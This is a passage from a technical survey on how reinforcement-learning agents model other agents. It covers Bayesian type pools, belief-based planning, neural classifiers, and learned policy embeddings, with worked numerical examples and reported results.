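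A designer who does believe in a reward can still use a pool. In the fruit grid, take values of θ₁ and θ₂ spaced 0.25 apart, which gives nine values for each fruit and 81 combinations. For each combination, solve the soft Bellman equations to get a table of 125 action probabilities, and store the table with its θ. All the solving happens before deployment. Afterwards, each observed move costs the ego agent one lookup and one multiplication per candidate. (AdaptPool stored the ego agent's responses instead.)

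With only these 81 candidates, the method is Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning on a coarse grid. The designer can then add the edge-walking script as an 82nd candidate, which reward estimation cannot do. But the grid grows very quickly with the number of parameters. Ten kinds of fruit at the same spacing would require about 3.5 billion policies, whereas an estimator that adjusts θ gradually does not need to list the alternatives.

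Designers without a reward model can get types in other ways. Albrecht and colleagues mention having experts write them by hand, using programs to generate them from the problem description, and applying machine learning to records of past play.

### The update, one step at a time

Write μₖ for the policy of candidate k. After n observed moves, Bayes' rule gives

P(k | moves so far) is proportional to P(k) · μₖ(b₁ | s₁) · μₖ(b₂ | s₂) · … · μₖ(bₙ | sₙ).

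Suppose the pool has three candidates. Candidate A steps towards the first fruit with probability 0.8, B with probability 0.5 and C with probability 0.2. Otherwise, each steps towards the second fruit. The ego agent starts by giving each candidate equal probability, then sees the other agent step towards the first fruit twice, then the second, then the first again.

| Latest step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
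| None yet | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| First fruit | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| First fruit | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Second fruit | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| First fruit | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

The last row comes from dividing 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.1024 for A, 0.0625 for B and 0.0064 for C by their sum. A single step towards the second fruit erased nearly all of A's lead over B, because A rarely makes such a step.

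We can work out how fast the belief settles from the log odds. A step towards the first fruit adds log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 to the log odds of A against B, and a step towards the second subtracts 0.92. If A is the true policy, the other agent takes these steps 80% and 20% of the time, so the average gain per step is

0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92 = 0.19,

which is KL(A; B). Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to log odds of 4.6, so separating A from B typically takes about 24 steps. The divergence between A and C is 0.83, and separating those two takes about six.

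Enlarging the pool doesn't slow this down much if the added policies are easy to tell from A. With 999 other policies, all as different from A as C is, the ego agent would need about 14 steps to be equally sure. In practice, a big pool also contains similar policies, which take longer to tell apart. Distinguishing a policy that picks the first fruit 80% of the time from one that does so 75% of the time takes over 600 steps. Confusing these two usually does little harm, since the same response will do nearly as well against either.

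Albrecht and colleagues prove that the ego agent's predictions of future play become arbitrarily accurate if the other agent keeps the same type throughout, the pool contains that type, and the prior gives every candidate a positive probability. However, the ego agent may never find out which type it faces. In their example, two types cooperate as long as the ego agent does. After a betrayal, one type stops cooperating for good with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. If the ego agent betrays the other agent and cooperation ends forever, the ego agent can predict the rest of the game perfectly, but both types remain possible.

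In their experiments, the choice of prior had a significant effect on long-term payoffs, even though one might expect the prior to stop mattering after enough observations. The size of the effect depended on how far ahead the ego agent planned. This could happen if early decisions, made while the prior still dominates the belief, change the game in ways that later knowledge can't reverse.

### Three ways to act on a belief

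Suppose the ego agent has seen the four steps above and has to choose between two responses. The bold response is worth +10 against A, −10 against B and 0 against C. The cautious response is worth 4 against any of them.

The simplest rule is to respond to the most likely type, which here is A, so the ego agent chooses the bold response. It can compute the response to each type in advance, as Albrecht and Stone note in their survey, and then just look one up. But this rule ignores the 36% chance that the other agent is B.

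An ego agent that takes the entire belief into account calculates the bold response's expected value as

0.60 × 10 − 0.36 × 10 + 0.04 × 0, or about 2.3 before rounding the probabilities.

This is less than 4, so it plays cautiously. The bold response is better only when A's probability exceeds B's by more than 0.4.

The ego agent can do better still by planning for how its belief will change. Suppose it can watch one more step before deciding. The step has a 67% chance of being towards the first fruit, which would raise A's probability to 0.72, lower B's to 0.27, and make the bold response worth 4.4. Otherwise the ego agent plays cautiously and gets 4. The average is about 4.3, so watching another step is worthwhile if the delay reduces the reward by less than about 0.3. Learning the type for certain would raise the average to 7.6.

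*Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012) applied Bayesian beliefs to poker, where both the opponent's cards and its strategy are hidden. It tested responding to the most likely strategy, to the full belief, and to a strategy drawn at random from the belief. Random draws are easy to compute and make the ego agent vary its play while it is unsure, but they can't select a compromise, such as the cautious response, unless it is also the best response to some particular strategy.

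Albrecht and colleagues use a general algorithm for planning ahead called Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination. If h is the history so far, the value of the ego agent's action a is

E(a | h) = Σ P(k | h) · Σ μₖ(b | h) · Q(a, b | h),

where the outer sum runs over the types and the inner one over the other agent's actions. The value of a joint action is

Q(a, b | h) = Σ T(s′ | s, a, b) · [r + γ · max E(a′ | h′)],

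where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, r is the ego agent's reward for this step, and h′ is the history with the new step added. The important detail is that E(a′ | h′) uses the belief the ego agent would hold after that step. An action that would reveal the other agent's type therefore scores higher, because it leads to better decisions later, and the designer doesn't need to add a separate bonus for exploring.

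Doing this exactly takes too much computation. In the fruit grid, each turn has 25 joint actions, so looking ten turns ahead means considering about 95 trillion sequences, even without the slips. Practical systems plan fewer turns ahead or sample possible futures.

### Monitoring one assumed policy

Ghosh and colleagues cited the Switching Agent Model, published by Everett and Roberts in 2018, as closely related to their work. *Learning Against Non-Stationary Agents with Opponent Modeling & Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents it as a way to handle both agents that change gradually as they learn and agents that change suddenly.

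The model learns the other agent's policy from observed states and actions, using what *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes as a Bayesian neural network. Such a network uses a range of plausible weights instead of a single set, so it can indicate how uncertain its predictions are. The ego agent learns its responses with DDPG, a reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions such as steering angles. Over time, it builds a library of the policies it has met and its responses to them.

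During play, the ego agent assumes that the other agent is following one policy and keeps a running total of how far the observed actions depart from it. Older departures count for less, so ordinary randomness doesn't add up forever. If the total passes a threshold, the ego agent concludes that the other agent has switched policy. In *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs*, Mridul, Khan and colleagues (2024) point out that the model has no explicit rule for how quickly to discount older departures or which response to use next.

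Their own system, OPS-DeMo, supplies these details for stochastic policies. It starts with a bank of possible opponent policies and a trained response to each. If the assumed policy assigns probability p to an action, the error for that action is 1 − p. An agent that follows the policy produces an average error of Σ p(1 − p), summed over the actions. For an agent that follows some other policy, Mridul and colleagues assume an average error of (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of actions. The rate at which errors fade depends on both averages.

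With candidate A, a step towards the first fruit gives an error of 0.2 and a step towards the second gives 0.8. The average error is 0.32 if A is right, and the system assumes it is 0.5 if A is wrong. With candidate B, the error is 0.5 whatever the other agent does. The running error can therefore never show that B is wrong, whereas Bayes' rule would pick out A after a couple of dozen steps. But Bayes' rule only compares candidates with one another, so one of them will come out ahead even if they all fit badly. An error threshold can show that the current assumption fits badly even when there is no better one to replace it.

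### Types with adjustable parameters

A pool is wasteful if many of its candidates differ only in a few numbers. A learning agent might have a learning rate, a discount factor and a rate of random exploration. Allowing ten values for each means storing and running 1,000 copies of the same program. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters*, instead keep one copy of each type, with a current estimate of its parameters. After each observation, the ego agent

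1. chooses which types to update;
2. re-estimates the parameters of those types;
3. corrects their internal memory if it depends on the old parameter values, for instance if a type has stored a destination that it would no longer have chosen;
4. applies Bayes' rule to all the types, using their current parameters.

The result combines a pool with a parameter estimator. One type in the pool could be "noisily optimal for some θ", with θ as its parameters, alongside types that have no reward function.

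Albrecht and Stone compare three ways of estimating the parameters. Gradient ascent shifts the estimate to make the latest action more probable and keeps no record of earlier evidence. Approximate Bayesian updating keeps a probability curve over the possible values, stored as a polynomial so that multiplying and refitting it takes little computation. Global optimisation searches for the values that best explain the whole history, but tries only ten points per update to save time.

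The test was a foraging game in which agents have to stand next to an item and load it together, and their combined skill levels must at least match the item's level. The other agents were of two leader types and two follower types, and their parameters were their skill level and the range and width of their field of view. The ego agent could see the entire grid and planned by simulating several hundred possible futures at each step.

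On a ten-by-ten grid, the ego agent collected all the items in 98% of games when it had the correct parameters for the true type, and in 71% with fixed random parameters. On a larger grid with three agents, the figures were 79% and 41%. With the wrong parameters, the ego agent sometimes repeated the same mistaken actions forever, with nothing in its belief to break the cycle. Global optimisation gave the highest completion rates of the three methods and came close to the results with correct parameters when allowed to try more points.

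The final beliefs on the smaller grid are less encouraging:

| How the ego agent set the parameters | Average final probability of the true type | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for the true type | 0.975 | – |
| Global optimisation, 50 points | 0.574 | – |
| Global optimisation, 10 points | 0.482 | about 1 |
| Approximate Bayesian updating | 0.401 | 0.05 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.313 | 0.03 |
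| Random and fixed | 0.314 | – |

Choosing among the four types at random would give 0.25. By the end of a game, every method put more than 90% of its belief on a single type on average. The ego agent was very confident but often wrong. Bayesian probabilities are calibrated only when one of the candidates is exactly right, including its parameters. The convergence theorem doesn't apply here either, because a type whose parameters keep changing is in effect a different type after each update.

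The method does save computation, because updating one type per step worked about as well as updating all four. The best rule for choosing the type treated the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, favouring types whose estimates were likely to change most while occasionally trying the others. Choosing types according to the current belief usually did worse, because the belief tended to settle on one type too early.

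### Planning when much is hidden

In many games, the ego agent can't see the entire state or what the other agent does. It needs a belief about the state, the other agent's policy and what the other agent has seen so far, since the policy's next action depends on that history. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the length of the game, so POTMMCP, the planner in *Combining a Meta-Policy and Monte-Carlo Planning for Scalable Type-Based Reasoning* (Schwartz, Kurniawati and Hutter, 2023), represents the belief as a sample of *particles*. Each particle is one complete guess, such as "the opponent is behind the wall, has seen me once, and is using policy 3". If 60 out of 100 particles contain policy 3, the ego agent gives that policy a probability of 60%.

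To choose a move, the planner repeats the following steps until its time runs out:

1. It draws a particle and starts a simulated game from that guess.
2. The simulated opponent acts according to the policy in the particle, while the ego agent's actions come from a tree of the situations it has already explored.
3. On reaching a new situation, the planner adds it to the tree and estimates its value.
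4. It uses the result to update the average value of every action along the way.

The ego agent then takes the action that the search tried most often, and keeps particles that are consistent with what it observes next.

In step 2, the planner picks the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average return from action a so far, N is the number of visits to the situation, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried a there, and c is a constant. P(a) is how promising a looked in advance, and it includes a small uniform component so that the search never rules out an action completely. The second term favours promising actions at first and shrinks as the search tries them.

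The advance guess comes from the pool. Before deployment, Schwartz and colleagues play the stored policies against one another for 1,000 games per combination and record the average returns in a table. When a particle contains policy 3, the planner suggests actions and estimates the value of new situations mostly by using the stored policies that did well against policy 3. They call this way of choosing stored policies the meta-policy. It requires no training beyond that of the pool's policies, and adding a new policy only requires filling in its entries in the table.

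Tests of POTMMCP used driving, pursuit and hunting games, the largest with four agents and about 10¹⁴ states, and pools of four or five policies. With the same planning time, POTMMCP received more reward than an adapted version of the best existing planner in every game. With 20 seconds per move, it searched about 13 steps ahead, compared with 5 for the other planner. In two games it matched an agent that knew the opponent's policy and used the best stored response. The probability it assigned to the true policy also rose during each game.

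Schwartz and colleagues prove that, with unlimited search time, the planner approaches the Bayes-optimal policy for its pool and prior. In practice, planning time is short. The planner used 100 particles per second of planning, so with a tenth of a second it had about ten, fewer than one per policy in the pools of 15 that the researchers also tried. It still performed well with these larger pools in the driving and pursuit games. However, the true policy was always in the pool, and the ego agent knew how often each policy would occur.

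### Replacing the update with a classifier

POTMMCP also needs a simulator that reproduces what every agent would see. Without one, the ego agent can't calculate how probable an observation is under each candidate, so it can't apply Bayes' rule directly. *RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to estimate the belief instead.

Their ego agent joins a team in a foraging or hunting game. It sees only a five-by-five window around itself, and it has no direct record of its teammates' actions. It has to work out which of several known teams it has joined, which of several known tasks they are doing, or both. Each combination of team and task is a candidate k. The explicit update multiplies the old probability of k by the probability of the latest observation z after the ego agent's action a:

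Σ Oₖ(z | y, a) · Tₖ(y | x, a) · bₖ(x), summed over all pairs of states x and y.

Here bₖ(x) is the probability that the game was in state x, Tₖ(y | x, a) is the probability that it moved to y, and Oₖ(z | y, a) is the probability of then seeing z. An earlier system stored these numbers in tables. The largest problem it was tested on had 4,831 states, and computing the responses took up to 12 hours.

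RecBayes uses a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, instead of such tables. For each candidate, the method trains a response by reinforcement learning, records the ego agent's observations and actions during training, and labels each recording with the candidate. The network is then trained to predict the label from the recording. The training penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label. It is 0.11 if p is 90% and 2.3 if p is 10%. The average penalty is lowest when the network outputs the true posterior probabilities, so the network learns to approximate Bayes' rule from examples.

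In deployment, the ego agent mixes its stored responses in proportion to its belief in each type. In the earlier example, it would play the bold response about 60% of the time, because that is the response to A. It would choose the cautious response only if that were the best response to B or C. Mixing responses is simpler than finding the best response to a mixture of types, but it can perform worse.

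Ribeiro and colleagues tested games with up to 970,200 states. They scored each ego agent on a scale from 0 for random play to 1 for the original teammate it replaced. One version of RecBayes scored above 0.9 in 10 of 12 settings and another in 11. But random play is so slow that this scale hides large differences. In the larger hunting game with an unknown task, the team needed 12 steps on average with the original teammate and 458 with the random agent. With the two versions of RecBayes it needed 79 and 59, which still scored 0.85 and 0.89. With agents that knew the task from the start it needed 16 or 18, so most of the delay seems to come from having to identify the task.

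The training data may contribute to this. The recordings for each candidate come from the response being trained for that candidate, and the network's input includes the ego agent's own actions. The network could therefore learn to identify which response the ego agent is playing instead of which team it has joined. In deployment, an early mistake could then reinforce itself, because the ego agent would act on the wrong belief and its actions would count as evidence for that belief. Any such error was temporary, since the network eventually identified the correct team and task in every setting.

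A general-purpose language model can act as the classifier too. Wallace, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *RECOLLAB*, used GPT-5 to identify partners in the cooking game Overcooked. They trained five types of partner by giving extra rewards for different jobs, such as filling pots or fetching plates, and trained a response to each. In every 400-step game, the ego agent

1. plays a default response for 20 steps;
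2. summarises the partner's behaviour in numbers, such as how long it stood by the plates;
3. turns these numbers into a written description;
4. retrieves the five most similar descriptions from a database of labelled games;
5. gives GPT-5 the description, the retrieved examples and a guide to how each type typically behaves;
6. switches to the response for the type that GPT-5 names, and keeps it for the rest of the game.

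A simpler version, CoLLAB, leaves out the retrieved examples. Wallace and colleagues compared both versions with logistic regression, a basic statistical classifier, and with PLASTIC, an established system that applies Bayes' rule to a set of known types. For each of three kitchens, the table gives the share of partners identified correctly, followed by the average return.

| Method | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantage | Coordination Ring |
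|---|---|---|---|
| True type known | – / 188 | – / 272 | – / 188 |
| ReCollab | 92% / 121 | 77% / 182 | 96% / 146 |
| Logistic regression | 96% / 130 | 69% / 201 | 81% / 140 |
| PLASTIC | 81% / 119 | 69% / 201 | 58% / 134 |
| CoLLAB | 66% / 103 | 39% / 150 | 35% / 66 |
| Default response throughout | – / 46 | – / 190 | – / 44 |

The retrieved examples helped GPT-5 a great deal. With them, it identified more partners than PLASTIC in all three kitchens. However, PLASTIC relied on hand-written likelihoods, so its errors may reflect those rather than Bayes' rule. Logistic regression did almost as well overall with a tiny fraction of the computation, which suggests that the results depended mostly on the choice of what to measure. The averages come from only five runs with different random seeds, and many of the differences in return are smaller than the variation between runs.

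The length of the trial period also mattered. In Coordination Ring, accuracy was little better than random after five steps, while 20 steps gave the highest accuracy and the highest return. Longer trials meant more time spent on a poor response, which sometimes left the pair in a pattern that was hard to break. Better identification didn't always lead to better results. In Asymmetric Advantage, ReCollab identified more partners than any other method but earned slightly less than an ego agent that never adapted.

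## Compressing policies into short vectors

A pool of 81 candidates for the fruit grid holds 81 separate tables of action probabilities, even though partners with θ = (+1, +0.5) and θ = (+1, +0.75) behave almost identically. With policy embeddings, one neural network can replace all these tables. The network takes the current state and a short vector as input, and changing the vector changes the policy it produces.

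The designer can then combine data from similar agents. If a designer fits a separate policy to each of 500 users, every user has to supply enough moves to fit one from scratch. A shared network learns what the users have in common from all of their moves, so the designer needs each user's own moves only to estimate a few numbers. A new agent can also fall between known ones. A partner who values the second fruit at +0.6 can have a vector between those for +0.5 and +0.75, whereas with a pool the designer has to pick one of the candidates or average their predictions.

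The reward parameters are already a vector of this kind, since two numbers determine all 125 probabilities. But the designer chooses what θ₁ and θ₂ stand for, while the coordinates of an embedding are learned. An embedding can therefore also represent the script that walks round the edge, which no value of θ produces.

### Encoders and decoders

Most systems train two networks together. The *encoder* turns a record of behaviour into a vector, and the *decoder* predicts behaviour from that vector. Suppose the encoder converts each step towards the first fruit into (1, 0) and each step towards the second into (0, 1), then takes the average. A partner who takes 70 steps towards the first fruit and 30 towards the second gets the vector (0.7, 0.3). The decoder takes this vector and the partner's cell, and predicts a step towards the first fruit with probability 0.7. A real encoder learns its conversion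 through training, which adjusts both networks until the decoder predicts well. The vector is much shorter than the record, so the encoder has to drop details that don't help the decoder predict.

Some systems learn the vector without a decoder. In *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016) fed a summary of the opponent's past moves into the network that values the ego agent's actions, and used the ego agent's own reward to train the hidden vector. They tested this in a simulated football game against an opponent that either attacked or only defended. Against the attacker, an ordinary network scored 0.81 on average, their two versions scored 0.87 and 0.88, and a specialist trained only against attackers scored 0.90. All of them scored about 0.5 against the defender. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues found that vectors trained only to predict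 the ego agent's future rewards also identify the opponent well above chance.

### Imitation and identification

Grover, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Policy Representations in Multiagent Systems*, proposed a method that several later papers use as a baseline. The encoder passes each observation o and action a through a small network f, then averages the results over an episode of T steps:

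z = (1/T) Σ f(oₜ, aₜ).

Averaging discards the order of events, so an agent that changes its policy halfway through gets the same kind of vector as one that mixes the two policies throughout.

The *imitation objective* uses two different episodes by the same agent. The encoder turns one of them into a vector z, and the decoder uses z to predict the actions in the other. Training maximises

Σ log π(a | o, z), summed over the observations and actions in the second episode.

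The decoder has to predict a different episode, so the vector helps only if it records habits that persist across episodes, not one-off events. Suppose half of all partners step towards the first fruit 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Without an embedding, the best single prediction is 50%, which scores log 0.5 = −0.69 per step. With a vector that separates the two groups, the average score rises to −0.33.

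The *triplet objective* trains the encoder to tell agents apart. It takes a reference vector r from one episode, a positive vector p from another episode by the same agent, and a negative vector n from an episode by a different agent. The penalty is

[1 + exp(‖r − n‖ − ‖r − p‖)]⁻²,

where ‖r − n‖ is the distance between r and n. If both are equally far from r, the penalty is 0.25. If n is 2 units further away than p, it falls to 0.01, and if n is 2 units closer, it rises to 0.78. Vectors from one agent therefore cluster together, away from those of other agents.

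The hybrid objective is the imitation score minus λ times the triplet penalties. Grover and colleagues tried four values of λ between 0.01 and 0.5 and kept the one that did best on held-out episodes.

They test whether the embeddings generalise in two ways. In *weak generalisation*, the encoder's training data includes both agents but no games between them. In *strong generalisation*, the encoder has to embed new agents from a few episodes.

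### Sumo wrestlers and listeners

The first test was RoboSumo, a wrestling game between simulated four-legged robots. Grover and colleagues trained 25 agents, recorded ten episodes for every pair, and embedded each episode as a vector of 100 numbers. To measure strong generalisation, they trained the encoder on 15 agents and ran the final test on five others.

The cluster ratio in the table is the average distance between embeddings of the same agent, divided by the average distance between embeddings of different agents. Lower is better, and 1 would mean that the embeddings don't distinguish agents. The accuracy is how often a classifier correctly predicts a win, loss or draw from both wrestlers' embeddings.

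| Objective | Cluster ratio, known agents | Cluster ratio, new agents | Accuracy, known agents | Accuracy, new agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Identification | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Hybrid | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The hybrid embeddings separated new agents as well as they separated known ones, but their accuracy at predicting outcomes fell from 0.73 for known agents to 0.56 for new ones. So embeddings can show that two episodes come from the same new agent without helping much to predict that agent's outcomes. Surprisingly, imitation alone produced tighter clusters than the objective designed for identification.

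Grover and colleagues then trained new wrestlers against five opponents, with the opponent's embedding as an extra input to the policy. These wrestlers and one trained without embeddings all learned to win almost every match against the training opponents. Against five unseen opponents, the wrestlers with embeddings did better than the one without, and the one with hybrid embeddings did best. Giving a wrestler the embedding of a different, randomly chosen opponent made it perform worse, which is good evidence that its policy was using the embedding. The wrestler with hybrid embeddings beat the one without embeddings 67% of the time.

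The second test, ParticleWorld, was cooperative. A speaker sees which of three landmarks is the target and sends a binary message to a listener, who then moves. The pair's reward is higher the closer the listener ends up to the target. The speaker's policy took an embedding of the listener as an extra input. With four unseen listeners, the average reward was −18.99 without an embedding and −17.20 with the hybrid embedding. With the training listeners it was about −11.7 either way, so the embedding closed only about a quarter of the gap between training and unseen listeners. The task was also easier than planned, because no method could train a useful speaker with all 28 listeners at once and Grover and colleagues kept only the 14 that had performed best.

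### When compression pays

*Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of policy embedding. Most of the experiments used two small versions of poker. Kuhn poker has three cards, one round of betting and 12 situations in which a player may have to act. Leduc poker has six cards, two rounds and 936 such situations. The policies were neural networks with random weights, 500 for training the encoders and 500 for evaluating them.

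A *weight autoencoder* compresses the numbers inside a policy's network and tries to reconstruct them. Their *trajectory encoder* sees only episodes of play and learns by contrast. From each of 16 policies it receives two episodes, giving 32 vectors. For each vector zᵢ, it has to pick out the vector zⱼ from the same policy among the other 31. The penalty is

−log [exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/t) / Σ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/t)], summed over all k other than i,

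where sim is the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and t controls how sharply the penalty responds to differences. Guessing would give a penalty of log 31, or about 3.4.

Wang and colleagues also included Grover's hybrid method and a *tabular baseline*, which lists the probability of every action in every situation. They used a linear formula to predict payoffs from each representation. The table shows how much each one reduced the squared error compared with always predicting the average payoff.

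| Representation | Against a random player, Kuhn | Against a random player, Leduc | Between two policies, Kuhn | Between two policies, Leduc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight autoencoder | 0% | 0% | −10% | −5% |
| Trajectory encoder | 71% | 28% | 47% | 9% |
| Grover's method | 72% | 32% | 52% | 19% |
| Full table | 72% | 22% | 78% | out of memory |

The weight autoencoder never did better than predicting the average. One likely reason is that networks with very different weights can behave identically, for example if they have the same hidden units in a different order. The embeddings learned from play were useful, and Grover's method was the better of the two at predicting payoffs.

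The trajectory encoder was better at identifying policies. Given five episodes from each of the 500 test policies, a linear classifier predicted which policy produced a new episode. On Leduc, it was right 57.8% of the time with the trajectory encoder and 38.9% with Grover's method, compared with 0.2% for random guessing. Wang and colleagues suggest that imitation preserves the action probabilities that payoffs depend on, while contrastive training keeps whatever distinguishes one policy from another.

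In Kuhn poker, the full table has only 24 numbers, fewer than the 128 in a learned embedding, so there is nothing to compress and the table is hard to beat. In Leduc, the table grows to 2,808 numbers, and the shorter embeddings did better against a random player. A linear formula with 2,808 inputs probably overfits with at most 500 policies to learn from. But the Leduc results varied a lot between the three random seeds, so the embeddings' advantage is uncertain. Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe is larger, with about 500,000 situations, and its table didn't fit in memory. In that game, Grover's method reduced the error against a random player by 48.5%, and the trajectory encoder reduced it by 9%. An ego agent that can only watch can't use the table either, because building it requires querying the other agent's policy in every situation.

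Recognising an opponent was much easier than exploiting one. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues compared the embeddings of 50 new opponents with those of 450 stored policies, whose payoffs were known, and used the similarities to choose a stored policy to play against each opponent. In the bluffing game Liar's Dice, choosing by trajectory embeddings gave an average payoff of 0.351, compared with 0.343 for the stored policy with the best average record and 0.538 for the best choice against each opponent. Trajectory embeddings therefore captured about 4% of the possible gain, even though they identified opponents almost 90% of the time, and Grover's method captured none of it.

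### Fitting the vector to the episode

An encoder can also learn to identify agents by details unrelated to their policies. If one partner started every recorded game beside the first fruit, the encoder could recognise that partner by position alone and fail when the partner started elsewhere. Kang and Narasimhan (2026), in *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior*, try to avoid such shortcuts by dropping the encoder. They train a shared network that maps states to actions and depends on a vector of 64 numbers. For a new episode, they freeze the network and adjust only the vector, in 40 small steps, to reproduce the observed actions as closely as possible.

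The most favourable result for the fitted vectors comes from a simulated hopping robot, tested in states unlike those used for training. With the longest recordings, the vectors identified the robot's policy every time, compared with 76% for the best encoder. However, that encoder predicted actions more accurately, with a median squared error of 0.31 against 0.40, so good prediction doesn't guarantee that the vectors separate policies. These figures come from only two random seeds. On real data, the fitted vectors identified Formula 1 drivers 19% of the time, ahead of 15% for the next best method, but chess players only 50% of the time, behind 70% for an encoder.

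*VPE* (2018) uses a similar idea to adapt to new tasks. It keeps the trained networks fixed and searches for the coordinates of the new task, skipping dimensions that carry little information. One version of the search tries different coordinates and measures the resulting reward, which an assistant couldn't do after deployment.

### A belief over embeddings

A single vector doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. Papoudakis and Albrecht (2020), in *Variational Autoencoders for Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Systems*, use an encoder that returns a mean and a spread for each coordinate, and so defines a probability distribution q(z) over embeddings. Before any observation, each coordinate has a standard bell-shaped prior p(z), with mean 0 and variance 1. Training maximises

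average of log P(moves | z), for z drawn from q, minus KL(q; p).

The first term rewards vectors that explain the observed moves, and the second penalises departing from the prior. For one coordinate with mean m and standard deviation s, the penalty is ½(m² + s² − 1 − log s²). Going from the prior to m = 1 and s = 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.82, so it improves the objective only if it raises the log probability of the moves by more than that. A long, consistent record of moves will justify the change, unlike a few ambiguous ones.

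This is an approximation to Bayes' rule. The maximised quantity equals the log probability of the moves minus the KL divergence from q to the true posterior, so for a fixed decoder, increasing this quantity brings q closer to the posterior. Designers often multiply the KL penalty by a constant, which makes the belief more or less cautious than Bayes' rule would.

Papoudakis and Albrecht tested one version that uses the opponent's observations and actions and another that uses only the ego agent's own observations, actions and rewards. In each of four games, they used five opponents for training and five for testing. The version with more information got higher returns against familiar opponents but did poorly against unfamiliar ones in two games that depend on communication. Similarly, Grover's embeddings carried the most information about which opponent was playing, but this did not reliably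 lead to higher returns. The version with only local information did worse against unfamiliar opponents in the same two games when it was not given rewards or the end-of-episode signal. An assistant that cannot see its reward would face a similar limitation.

The belief can also be a set of weights on particular points in the embedding space. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, first train a variational encoder and decoder on games of Overcooked between artificial agents. They group the embeddings into clusters and use the decoder to generate training partners from each cluster. The ego agent learns a response to each. In play, it starts with equal weights wₖ on the cluster centres zₖ. After the partner takes action b in state s, the new weight is proportional to

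wₖ · P(b | s, zₖ)^η.

With η = 1, this is Bayes' rule, with points in the embedding space as the candidates. The method then spreads a small share of the total weight evenly over all clusters, so every cluster remains available if the partner changes strategy. The ego agent acts on the cluster with the highest weight. Li and colleagues chose this over encoding the partner's moves directly because people play differently from the agents in the training data, which can make an encoder unreliable.

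With 12 held-out artificial partners, this agent scored highest in three of four kitchens. In the fourth, where the layout forces a strict division of labour, a simpler agent trained on the original population did better. In an experiment with 119 people in three of the kitchens, teams with the adaptive agent scored significantly higher than teams with either of two other agents. However, the adaptive agent can adapt well only to partners who resemble those in its training data. Meta-learning systems such as MeLIBA extend this approach by training a network to maintain a belief over embeddings from one moment to the next.

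### Using only the ego agent's own observations

In many settings the ego agent sees too little of the other agent to encode its behaviour. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, present a method called LIAM (Local Information Agent Modelling), which needs the other agent's data only during training. At each step, a recurrent encoder turns the ego agent's past observations and actions into a vector zₜ. From this vector, a decoder tries to reconstruct what the other agent sees, oₜ, and does, bₜ. Training minimises the average over time of

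‖ô(zₜ) − oₜ‖² − log P(bₜ | zₜ),

where ô(zₜ) is the reconstructed observation. After training, the designer discards the decoder, and the ego agent's policy takes zₜ as an extra input.

In one test game, two agents each have to reach the landmark of their own colour, but each can see only the other's colour. They must tell each other through messages whose meaning they don't know in advance. The ego agent sends different messages and watches how its partner moves in response. After ten steps, the decoder recovered the ego agent's own colour from the vector over 90% of the time. In one episode, a red agent set off for the blue landmark at step 7, then changed course as more evidence came in.

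In this game and two others, foraging and predator-and-prey, LIAM's returns were closer to those of a version given all the other agents' observations and actions than to those of an agent with no explicit model. A variational version did worse in the colour game, and Papoudakis and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty making the vectors less informative. The evaluation used the same ten policies per game as the training, so it doesn't show how LIAM performs with unfamiliar policies. The method fails if the other agent's actions don't affect what the ego agent observes. *TransAM* (2025), by Wallace, Siddique and Cao, who also built ReCollab, uses a transformer to encode the ego agent's local observations, again with a fixed set of policies for the other agents.

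### Matching distances between policies

The triplet penalty treats any two agents with different labels as different, even if they behave identically. Jiang, Yu and Lu (2021), in *Metric Policy Representations for Opponent Modeling*, instead train the encoder so that distances between vectors match distances between policies. For policies i and j, the penalty is

(‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)².

When the set of actions is finite, they record how often each joint action occurs with each policy. This gives frequencies fᵢ and fⱼ, from which they compute dᵢⱼ = KL(fᵢ; fⱼ) + KL(fⱼ; fᵢ). For continuous actions, they use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of samples has to move to match the other.

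Suppose three partners go left 73%, 50% and 27% of the time and right otherwise, while the ego agent's actions are the same in all three cases. The outer two partners are 0.92 apart, and the middle one is 0.23 from each. No arrangement of points can match these distances exactly, because the path through the middle point would be 0.46 long, shorter than the direct distance of 0.92. The best compromise places the partners on a line with gaps of about 0.39, which keeps the 50% partner in the middle.

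In one experiment, a defender guarded a target and chased the ego agent once it came within a certain distance. The ego agent trained against defenders with distances of 0.1, 0.3, 0.75 and 1.0, then faced one with 0.5. The new defender's vectors fell where expected among the others, and the ego agent earned more with the metric method than with action prediction, triplet training or no embedding. The metric method also did best in a continuous-control game and against seven unseen shooters in simulated football. However, Jiang and colleagues deliberately included the same shooter twice under different labels, a situation the triplet penalty handles badly.

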